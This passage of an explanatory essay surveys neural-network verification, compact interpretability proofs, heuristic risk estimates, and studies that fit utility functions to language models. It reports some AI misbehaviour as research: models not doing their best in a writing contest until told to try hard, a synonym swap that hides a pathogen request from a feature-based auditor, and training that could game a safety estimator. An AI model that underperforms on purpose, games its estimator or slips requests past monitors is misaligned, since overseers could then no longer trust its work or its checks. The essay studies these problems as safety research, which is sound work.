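| Estimates how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000–262,000 | The estimate stays within a range, or moves the right way as readings change |
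| Plans power flows in a grid | 4,000–680,000 | The plan breaks physical limits by no more than a set tolerance |
| Classifies photos (VGGNet16) | 138 million | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |

The contest's winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or about 94%. It proved the claim in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. This success rate is a poor guide to networks in general, because several of the people who proposed problems had simplified their networks to make them easier to verify. For example, the photo-classifying transformers have only two or three layers and label about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A deliberately basic verifier, which looks for a counterexample and then tries bound propagation without splitting, settled 46% of the problems.

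Engineers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but the guarantees remain far from complete. One network in the contest, trained in this way to recognise ten kinds of object, correctly classifies 83.5% of ordinary test images. For 66% of the test images, α,β-CROWN can prove that the network's answer stays correct under tiny changes to the image. A network of the same design, trained for changes four times as large, classifies 57% correctly, and its answers are proved to stay correct under those larger changes for 35%. Of 60,000 problems of this kind, 5% remained unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

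A verdict of "proved" also depends on the verifier having no bugs. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for the program that came fourth and one for the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but real computers round, and the same weights can give slightly different outputs on different software. The organisers therefore have to fix a software version to decide whether a borderline counterexample counts.

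### Small changes and the changes people care about

Most of the image problems concern *local robustness*. The verifier gets one picture and has to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel value changes by more than a small amount, such as 1/255 of the full range. This property is easy to write down, but it simplifies what people want. The buyer of a self-driving car wants it to recognise a stop sign in the rain, at dusk and behind a branch. If the camera moves slightly, a pixel at the edge of the sign can go from white to black, which is 255 times the permitted change. The proof doesn't cover the new picture, even though it shows the same sign.

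Some of the contest's problems use more realistic changes to the input. One set covers camera movements, but some are only a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree. Another uses a second network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so the proof covers only the distortions that network can produce. The sentence problems start from a list of paraphrases, which another model turns into points in space. The verifier checks every point in the smallest box around them, but that box may not include paraphrases that nobody listed.

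These proofs use the real network but an idealised specification. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) deliberately calls what verifiers check "properties" rather than "specifications". The proofs are also mostly local, so proving a property for a thousand pictures guarantees nothing about the next picture.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

An engineer could prove something about all inputs without trying each one by working out how the network does its job and basing the proof on that. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on networks small enough that they could also check every input.

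The 151 networks were trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each was a one-layer version of the transformer, the design behind language models, and was trained from a different random starting point. On average, the networks gave the right answer for 99.92% of sequences. Each network divides its *attention* among the four numbers, averages their contributions weighted by their shares of attention, and outputs the number with the highest score.

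Gross and colleagues found that the networks attend more to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4. Given 20, 50, 51 and 30, a network gives about 77% of its attention to 51 and nearly all the rest to 50. The networks copy reliably except for the smallest numbers, roughly those up to 6. Only about 0.01% of sequences contain no larger number.

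Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy over all sequences, and has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain calculation, applied to the weights of *any* network of this design, never overstates its accuracy. The second is a record of that calculation for one particular network. The record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the amount of arithmetic in it. They devised 102 proof strategies and tried them on all 151 networks. Here are five of them, with average results:

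| Strategy | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Look at only two numbers at a time | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without an averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |
| Put a crude limit on a component that hardly matters | 0.0003% | 2 million |

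The second strategy works because attention takes averages. If a network is right about 10, 10, 50, 30 and about 20, 20, 50, 30, and about a few similar sequences, it must also be right about 10, 20, 50, 30. The proof can therefore skip every sequence with four different numbers. This reduces the computation far more for longer sequences. With ten numbers instead of four, checking every sequence would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while the computation for the second strategy would grow only about sixfold. The guarantee is a few points lower because the proof uses the worst case for anything left unchecked, such as the order of the numbers.

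The shorter proofs rely on more worst-case assumptions, and can go wrong in the same way as intervals. Suppose one part of a network adds y to a score and another adds −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −0.5 and 0.5. The total is z, so it never falls below −0.5. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately gets 0 − 10.5 = −10.5. The averaging trick takes the second part's average over z, which is −y, and moves it into the first part. The worst cases are then 0 and −0.5, which add up to the correct minimum of −0.5. This trick raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

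Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was usually better for networks that more closely followed the simple rule about larger numbers. Researchers can therefore use compact proofs to grade explanations of a network. If an explanation is wrong or leaves a lot out, the proof built on it will be long or its guarantee will be weak.

### Errors with no pattern

The main obstacle is the part of a network that no explanation covers. Suppose a million errors of 0.01 each are positive or negative at random. They typically add up to about 10, because most of them cancel out. But a proof can't rely on this cancellation unless somebody shows why it happens. Otherwise the proof has to allow for the worst case, in which the errors add up to 10,000.

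Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. They could replace the complete table of attention scores with one simple pattern and make only a small error. But the network produces that table by multiplying several smaller ones. When they simplified the smaller tables separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, in which case a short proof may not exist.

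A minimum accuracy is also a weak guarantee of safety. A proof of 95.3% accuracy doesn't identify the sequences that make up the other 4.7%. Showing that a disaster happens on fewer than one input in a million would require a guarantee of 99.9999%, and the shorter proofs guaranteed far less.

Follow-up work has mostly kept to small networks and exact tasks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine mathematical operations such as rotations, and its own explanation gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. The networks that Gross and colleagues studied had no ordinary layers of ReLU units. Earlier researchers had treated these layers as a black box or explained them only by listing every input. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains what the layers do in networks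 that add numbers on a clock face. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to test explanations, however researchers arrived at them.

In 2026, researchers began to use verifiers on the explanations themselves. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) presents algorithms that find the *circuit*, or set of components, responsible for a behaviour in an image network, with guarantees that cover continuous ranges of inputs rather than a sample.

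*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) examines language models, where the results are less encouraging. Researchers usually explain a layer of a language model by training a simpler network to imitate it. The simpler network's units, called *features*, have readable labels. In one example, the strongest features for a request about cultivating a pathogen relate to pathogens. Swapping in a synonym changes the strongest features to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on them would let the request through. In one such stand-in for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, changing a single word replaced more than half of the 20 strongest features in the worst layer.

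Ladner and Althoff used a verifier to prove a limit on how far each stand-in can differ from the layer it imitates, and found that the gap widens in later layers. Special training cut the limit by about 90% for one layer. Even then, they could prove that only two or three of the top 20 features would survive a change of wording. Part of the instability comes from GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed after 21% of the single-synonym changes. They had to treat each layer separately because verifiers can't yet handle the full model. Any compact proof about a language model using such stand-ins would have to allow for this gap at every layer.

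### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center, a research group that wants to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification, proposes giving up proof to deal with patternless errors. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from how mathematicians guess. If 10% of a company's invoices arrive on a Monday and 20% are for more than 500 dollars, a sensible first guess is that 2% meet both conditions, presuming the two are unrelated. Learning that the biggest supplier sends its bills on Mondays should raise the estimate.

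Christiano and colleagues call this kind of reasoning a *heuristic argument*. They want to find a *heuristic estimator*, a formal procedure that takes a quantity and any arguments about it, and returns a best guess of its value. New arguments can raise or lower the guess.

The small layer from earlier shows how to apply this to a network without running it. Suppose that a and b vary independently, each equally likely to take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The average of a + b is 1. The average of a − b is 0, and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.082. If we presume that a − b follows a bell curve, the average of ReLU(a − b) is about 0.4 times the standard deviation, or 0.033. The estimate for the average of y is therefore 1 − 0.033 = 0.967, which matches the true average to three decimal places.

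Now suppose that a is the amount on an invoice, b is the amount the company ordered, and the two are nearly always equal. Then a − b is nearly always 0 and the average of y is close to 1. The arithmetic in the first estimate was correct, but it relied on a false presumption.

Heuristic arguments handle the million small errors easily. If there is no known pattern in the errors, the estimator treats them as having none and puts their total at about 10 instead of 10,000. Gross and colleagues similarly suggest moving from worst-case to typical-case guarantees.

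Researchers usually estimate how often a network behaves a certain way by running it on random inputs and counting. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains why this isn't enough for rare catastrophes, which random inputs hardly ever trigger. An estimate calculated from the network's weights might reveal the risk without anyone finding an input that triggers a catastrophe.

So far, this works for untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's latest paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units each. Its new algorithms, which extend the calculation with averages and spreads, beat sampling over computing budgets that varied by a factor of ten million. In some cases, they were as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and their advantage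 was even greater for rare outputs.

Trained networks are much harder than random ones because training creates patterns that break the presumption of independence. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes one with 432 parameters. The group says that matching sampling on that network would be a major breakthrough, although its random networks are far larger, with about 200,000 weights between their hidden layers alone. It has also started a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better algorithms on random networks.

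The research relies on a conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes it as the claim that, for any network design, some estimator that reasons from the weights does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. Even if the conjecture is true, researchers still have to find the estimator and extend the result to trained networks.

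A serious drawback of giving up proof is that a new argument can overturn an estimate, but not a correct proof. A company that wants its product approved could therefore offer only the arguments that make the product look safe. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts sound heuristic arguments without accepting spurious ones.

The danger is greater if developers use the estimate in training. The group hopes to train a network until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably small. But training can lower the estimate either by making the network safer or by exploiting the estimator's mistakes, so the estimator has to stay accurate even as training exploits its errors. A proof avoids this problem because any network that passes satisfies the claim, however the developers found it. An estimate of one in a billion may still be more useful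 than a proof that nobody can complete, if people treat it as an estimate.

### When proofs become cheap to find

AI systems are already reducing the effort that verification takes. Two people at Stony Brook University had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the verifier *vibecheck* over two months. It came second in the 2026 contest, settling 3,108 problems in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

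Whether to trust a verifier written this way depends on its output. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on that input, but a bare verdict of "proved" is harder to check. The organisers hope eventually to require verifiers to output a full proof, which a much simpler program could check line by line. Then it wouldn't matter whether a person or an AI had found the proof, or how buggy the search was.

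General-purpose proof software isn't ready to prove claims about trained networks. In *interactive theorem provers*, people build a proof step by step and the software checks each step. Daggitt (2026) warns that merely writing a network down in such a system may crash the software.

AI could also save a lot of labour on compact proofs. Gross and colleagues had to work out their arguments for one very simple design, and other designs need new arguments. An AI system could try thousands of explanations and keep those that give the best guarantees. But even a very capable AI can't find a short proof if none exists, which may happen when errors have no pattern, and 3-SAT remains hard even if such an AI writes the verifier.

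Even if finding proofs becomes easier, someone also has to decide what to prove. In recent tests, coding agents found it at least as hard to state the right theorem about a program as to prove it. Daggitt (2025) breaks the task into steps. To show that two aircraft never collide, an engineer first uses a model of how aircraft move to prove that any controller that follows certain rules about distance and speed keeps them apart. She next translates those rules into conditions on the network's raw numerical inputs and outputs. She can then prove that the network meets those conditions. Theorem provers can help with the first step and verifiers with the last, but Daggitt's slides show only question marks in place of a tool for the translation.

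## Checking whether a trained system behaves as the model says

A large language model is far too big for today's verifiers, so an engineer who has to vouch for one may turn back to theorems about agents in general. The off-switch theorem, for example, covers any robot that maximises the human's expected utility, but it doesn't cover a language model that doesn't maximise anything. The engineer has to test how closely the model resembles the agent in the theorem, and anyone who expects intelligence to be messy will expect a poor match. Some researchers ask models to choose between pairs of outcomes and check whether a utility function explains the choices. Others run a model on the same task many times and check whether it keeps making the same mistakes.

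### The conditions behind a utility function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied agents that choose between *lotteries*, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that an agent chooses as if it maximised expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions.

- *Completeness:* given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
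- *Transitivity:* if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence:* if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z, and likewise for any other odds.
- *Continuity:* if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

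Someone who prefers coffee to tea, but would rather have a 50% chance of tea than a 50% chance of coffee, violates the independence axiom, so no expected-utility function fits her choices.

The usual argument for expecting capable AI systems to meet these conditions is the money pump. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each swap to something it prefers, can trade A for C, C for B and B for A. It then has A again but is $3 poorer.

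An agent that knows about all three offers in advance avoids this. After the first swap, it prefers keeping C to continuing and ending up with A, so it stops. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. Gustafsson gives an argument of this kind for each of the four conditions.

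Writers on AI safety have often made a stronger claim, that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will choose strategies that are worse by its own standards unless it maximises expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that none of the theorems they cite proves this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses, and neither does Savage's. Dutch book arguments are about bets that are certain to lose, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem is about avoidable losses, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

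Thornley's main target is completeness. Suppose an agent doesn't prefer a Fabergé egg to a long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has a *preferential gap* between the egg and the album, and its preferences are incomplete.

Suppose such an agent has the egg and a dollar. Its preferences allow but don't force it to swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose the dollar. It can avoid being exploited in this way by following the rule "if I turned down an option earlier, I won't now choose anything I like less than that option". Having given up the egg and the dollar, it then refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. Thornley proves that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its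 strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it can look ahead.

The woman who couldn't rank writing against law protected herself by swapping only for something she definitely preferred, but she also needs to look ahead. If she is a bad writer and can become a good one only by practising law first, that rule stops her from taking up law.

Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences. One reply to Thornley is that an agent that remembers what it has turned down will behave much like one that ranks every option. That may be true after enough trades, but the apparent ranking would depend on which offers came first, and a theorem about maximisers assumes one fixed utility function. Thornley is right that nothing forces a capable system to have such a function, but a trained system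 might have one, and experiments are needed to find out.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

In the best-known experiments, reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they always used both orders of the options and combined the results. Here, a model "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that it picks that outcome more often.

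There are 124,750 pairs of 500 outcomes, so they asked about a selection, concentrating on pairs that looked close. They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. If outcome x has mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

P(the model picks x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should pick x 84% of the time. If one set of means and variances predicts choices that weren't used for the fitting, a single ranking explains most of what the model picks.

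The fit improved steadily with the models' scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The chance that three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% for the largest models, compared with 25% if each answer were a coin toss. Mazeika and colleagues also asked about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. Independence requires a lottery's utility to equal the average utility of its outcomes, and the fitted utilities came closer to this as the models became more capable.

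The models then answered open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. This is a strong tendency, but an expected-utility maximiser would name that option every time.

Forced choices also make it hard to tell indifference from a preferential gap, because the model must pick an option either way. An engineer could use Thornley's test and add a small bonus to one option. If the model chose both options equally often before the bonus and still does afterwards, it has a gap. In a Thurstonian fit, the gap would appear as a large variance, which is easy to mistake for noise.

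### When the question changes

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording affected their results for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The two models' rankings hardly changed, but every version of the questions still forced them to choose.

One of the most widely reported results of *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked the same model to compare lives from 11 countries. They found unequal preferences again when they used a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but when they added a fifth option, "no preference", the model chose it for every pair of countries.

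GPT-4o may still have a utility function, since an agent that values all lives equally has one. But the four-point and five-point scales produce different functions, and to apply a theorem about an agent that maximises U, we need to know which of them is U. The forced ranking may only be a consistent way of breaking ties.

Other format changes also had large effects. Khan and colleagues gave an opinion survey to five models from different companies, and reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of a phrase. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries. In another test, models rated job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results for three of the six cultural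 dimensions.

Some researchers now build variation into the test. *Mind the Gap* (2026), for instance, uses five wordings of each question about values and combines the answers. This reduces the influence of any one wording, but the engineer still has to decide which formats resemble the system's actual work.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has mostly confirmed that more capable models have more orderly preferences. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of preference cycles on questions from Quora. Part of this correlation comes from weak models that favour whichever option is in a certain position. Without the most biased models, the correlation on Quora is −0.60. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, it is only −0.25, which could easily be chance with 13 models.

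A model whose choices rarely form cycles can still be inconsistent in other ways. Suppose it picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If its choices come from a single ranking with the same noise for every outcome, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. A model that picks A over C only 60% of the time has no cycle but fails this condition, called *strong stochastic transitivity*. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant failures for every model and data set it covers, even with the wording and order fixed. The paper proposes that these failures occur because a model switches between several rankings.

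The evidence against a single ranking is weaker than it looks, because the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues allows more noise in the utilities of some outcomes than others. Suppose A's utility averages 1 with a standard deviation of 2, while B's is always 0.5 and C's is always 0. A system with these utilities picks B over C every time but A over C only 69% of the time, even though its average utilities never change. To rule out a single utility function, researchers also have to rule out uneven noise.

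*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) studies how models choose between risky options when they answer with a single token (a word or part of a word), before any reasoning. Their choices rarely form cycles, and every model tested avoids risk to some degree. The paper leaves open whether these preferences last once a model starts to deliberate. An agent planning a long task does deliberate, and the cover letters suggest that deliberation can change its answers.

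The most important question for a theorem about maximisers is whether the fitted utilities affect anything besides the questionnaire answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had done, and the fits predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. Then they asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told it that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which prize was on offer.

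Entries written for a highly ranked outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were not doing their best, since entries won 76.8% of the time when Zhou and Ackerman added a plain instruction to try hard. A maximiser would have done its best for both high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes, because even a low-ranked one, such as saving lives in a less favoured country, is better than nothing. The utility function described how the models answered one type of question, but there was no sign that it guided their writing.

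### Consistent mistakes and random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, look at what models do when they get things wrong. A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should make the same mistake again and again, while a system with no stable goal should fail differently each time. They use a standard formula from statistics,

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error.

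Suppose a payment program scores 1 if it holds back a fraudulent invoice and 0 if it pays it. An engineer runs each of three such programs on the same invoice ten times.

| Program | Times it pays the swindler | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| B | 4 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 60% |
| C | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |

Program A might have learned that this supplier is trustworthy. Program B's average score is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target, so its squared bias is 0.16. Six of its scores are 0.4 above the average and four are 0.6 below it, so its variance is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Program C is the most incoherent of the three and also the safest. It can be both because the incoherence measure describes the pattern of the errors, not how many there are.

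For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on probabilities. If f is the set of probabilities that a model gives the answers in one run, then

average of −log f(right answer) = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f).

Here y is the distribution that puts all the probability on the correct answer, f̄ is the geometric mean of the model's probabilities over many runs (rescaled to add up to 1), and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The first term on the right corresponds to squared bias and the second to variance.

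The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about AI safety. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 switched between the two available answers on almost every run.

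Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. The pattern also held across runs on the same question, so it isn't only because models reason for longer on harder questions. Runs with longer reasoning than usual were much more incoherent than shorter ones, but about equally accurate. This doesn't prove that long reasoning causes scattered answers, since uncertainty could cause both. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all of them except Sonnet 4.

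The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, their errors became more random or stayed about the same, though this trend was noisy. Gemma 3 models behaved similarly, but Llama 3 models' errors didn't become more random on hard questions. Some of the consistent errors on easy questions may come from faulty answer keys, since the calculation assumes the keys are correct.

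Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks ended up closer to the target, but their bias shrank faster than their variance as size increased, so they seemed to learn where the target was sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

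Averaging ten independent attempts cuts the variance to a tenth, so program B's variance would fall from 0.24 to 0.024, but its squared bias would stay at 0.16. A company can average repeated decisions about an invoice, but only before it sends any payment.

The researchers conclude that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This goes well beyond the evidence. Bias can only be measured against a known right answer, so nearly all the tasks had one, and the researchers thought none of the tasks meaningfully rewarded the wrong thing. They acknowledge that a badly chosen training goal could make bias dominate as models improve. For example, a program trained to clear its inbox quickly might consistently send money to swindlers.

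### Orderly preferences and disorderly work

As models get larger, their preferences become more coherent, but their failures on hard tasks tend to become less coherent. Both can be true because Mazeika and colleagues average over repeated answers to find the underlying ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measure the scatter that this averaging removes. Mazeika and colleagues also ask simpler questions, such as a choice between a kayak and less poverty, which the model answers with one letter and no visible reasoning. On short, easy questions, Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models were more consistent.

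A program can have consistent preferences and still make mostly random errors. Suppose it always prefers paying an honest supplier to paying a swindler, and its choices between outcomes never form a cycle. Processing a batch of invoices takes it 40 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of a random slip that ruins the batch. It will ruin about a third of its batches, in a different way each time. Its answers to a questionnaire about its preferences would fit a utility function almost perfectly. But if an engineer scored each good batch 1 and each ruined batch 0, the squared bias would be about 0.11 and the variance about 0.22, so variance would make up about two-thirds of the error.

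The engineer has to decide which of these her theorem depends on. The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot takes the action with the highest expected utility, so she needs to know which actions the robot takes, not only whether it ranks outcomes consistently. In Nayebi's formula for an agent with ranked safety goals, random slips would count as planning error, no matter how well the agent had learned the goals.

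### What a good fit is worth

Suppose the engineer draws 1,000 choices at random from those the program faces in its work, and a fitted utility function predicts 944 of them. She can then be about 95% confident that it gets between 4% and 7% of such choices wrong. These errors weaken what she can conclude from any theorem that assumes the program always maximises. If the program departs from the behaviour the theorem predicts in 5% of cases, and bypasses the human each time, it will almost certainly do so at least once in 100 independent decisions. She needs a theorem that allows for an error rate, but some of these, such as Nayebi's, depend on the largest error in any situation, which she can't determine from a sample.

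Her confidence also covers only choices like those in the sample. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), six models were trained on decisions with stated utilities. Afterwards, three of them misapplied the utilities in fewer than 2% of cases when they could reason first and the problem took a familiar form. The improvement carried over well to new subjects but less well to new ways of setting out the decision. On the least familiar of these, three models did worse than their untrained versions had when simply told to reason step by step.

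So the engineer should fit the model on some formats and test it on others, include a neutral answer where the real system would have one, and check the program's actions as well as its stated preferences. If the model still fits, she can report how often the program acted as the theorem assumes, on which inputs and in which formats. This is evidence that the theorem's premise is roughly true of the program in those conditions, but it doesn't prove the premise, and later invoices may arrive in untested formats.

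## Connecting the model to the world

An engineer who knows exactly how her program behaves still has to connect her model to the world the program acts in, such as a bank, an inbox or a road. Her argument that the system is safe needs two premises. The first is that every course of events the model allows is safe, which she can prove. The second is that the model allows whatever actually happens. She can't prove this inside the model, so she has to support it with measurements, inspections and checks while the system runs.

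An inexact model is good enough if it allows everything that can happen in the real world. For example, a proof that assumes a car's brakes take at least 5 metres per second off its speed every second also covers a car whose brakes take off 7. Engineers call such a model a *sound over-approximation*, and it usually also allows many things that never happen. If it allows too many of them, the system will be more cautious than necessary, but if it leaves out something that can happen, the guarantee may fail.

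### World model, specification and verifier

The best-known plan for advanced AI is set out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The paper calls a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from a world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a *verifier*. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model, and produces a proof or an upper bound on the chance of failure. The system itself can be a neural network whose workings nobody understands.

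The world model lets the verifier consider what happens after an output, which Jilk worried a filter couldn't do. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't replace this. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, they say, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. Even that overstates the evidence, since a car that failed once per million miles on average would have a 37% chance of such a run. The estimated failure rate also applies only to roads like the test roads, and other drivers may take more risks around self-driving cars once they are used to them.

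They grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Part | Bottom of the scale | Further up | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | 1: a trained black-box simulator; 3: causal models that experts have fully audited; 4: models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | 5: none needed, because the specification covers every possible world |
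| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI; 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 1: improvised tests; 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever; 8: a search that also shows how much it has left to cover | 10: a sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

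For a strong guarantee, the paper calls for a verifier at level 8 or above. The payment filter would reach level 10 because people can check its proof in a minute. It also needs almost no world model because it works with any inbox. But its specification is only at level 3, and its other scores are high because the engineer required so little of it.

For anything more ambitious she needs a model that might be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for this. Suppose a system provably meets its specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The system then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

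(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε is one in 100,000, the guarantee for that hour is only about 70%. A 99% guarantee would require ε to be below about one in 3.6 million, and measurement is the only way to find ε. Because the guarantee weakens with every step, it also helps to run a system for a limited time and shut it down unless the verifier approves it again.

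Engineers can get a world model quickly by training a network to predict what happens next, but accurate prediction isn't enough. *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. The engineer needs to know how much more dangerous a particular car becomes when its view gets worse, and she can't work that out from the correlation because people also drive differently in fog.

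### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the plan, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to machines in the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers could rule out bugs in the landing computer's design because they used a tool that explores every state a design can reach. But Mars missions have failed about half the time, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would therefore cut the failure rate from 50% to about 40%.

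Dickson is even more doubtful about biology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest an AI that would approve a DNA sequence only if the risk of harmful uses stayed below a set limit. Dickson replies that to predict what a new virus does to people, you would have to simulate whole human bodies for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell. He also points out that a proof that a drone can't crash would already be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, we should be able to name some.

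Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the plan took shape, objects that people argue it is feasible by talking about closed and well-understood domains, but argue it matters by talking about current and near-future AI. Those domains exclude ordinary language, which is what such AI mostly works in.

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answered both critics in 2025. She mainly argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 49. A model can also leave some probabilities open, as credal sets do. She argues that showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell is enough to guarantee that it can't infect people, without simulating a body. Like many over-approximations, this test would also reject some useful options, in this case certain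 gene therapies.

Her reply weakens Dickson's claim about simulation, but it also narrows the specification from "this sequence is harmless" to "this virus can't enter human cells", and Dickson had mentioned other ways for a sequence to do harm. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, prefers a machine that makes only the sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. The engineer then needs to prove only that the machine makes nothing else, and the board has to get the biology right.

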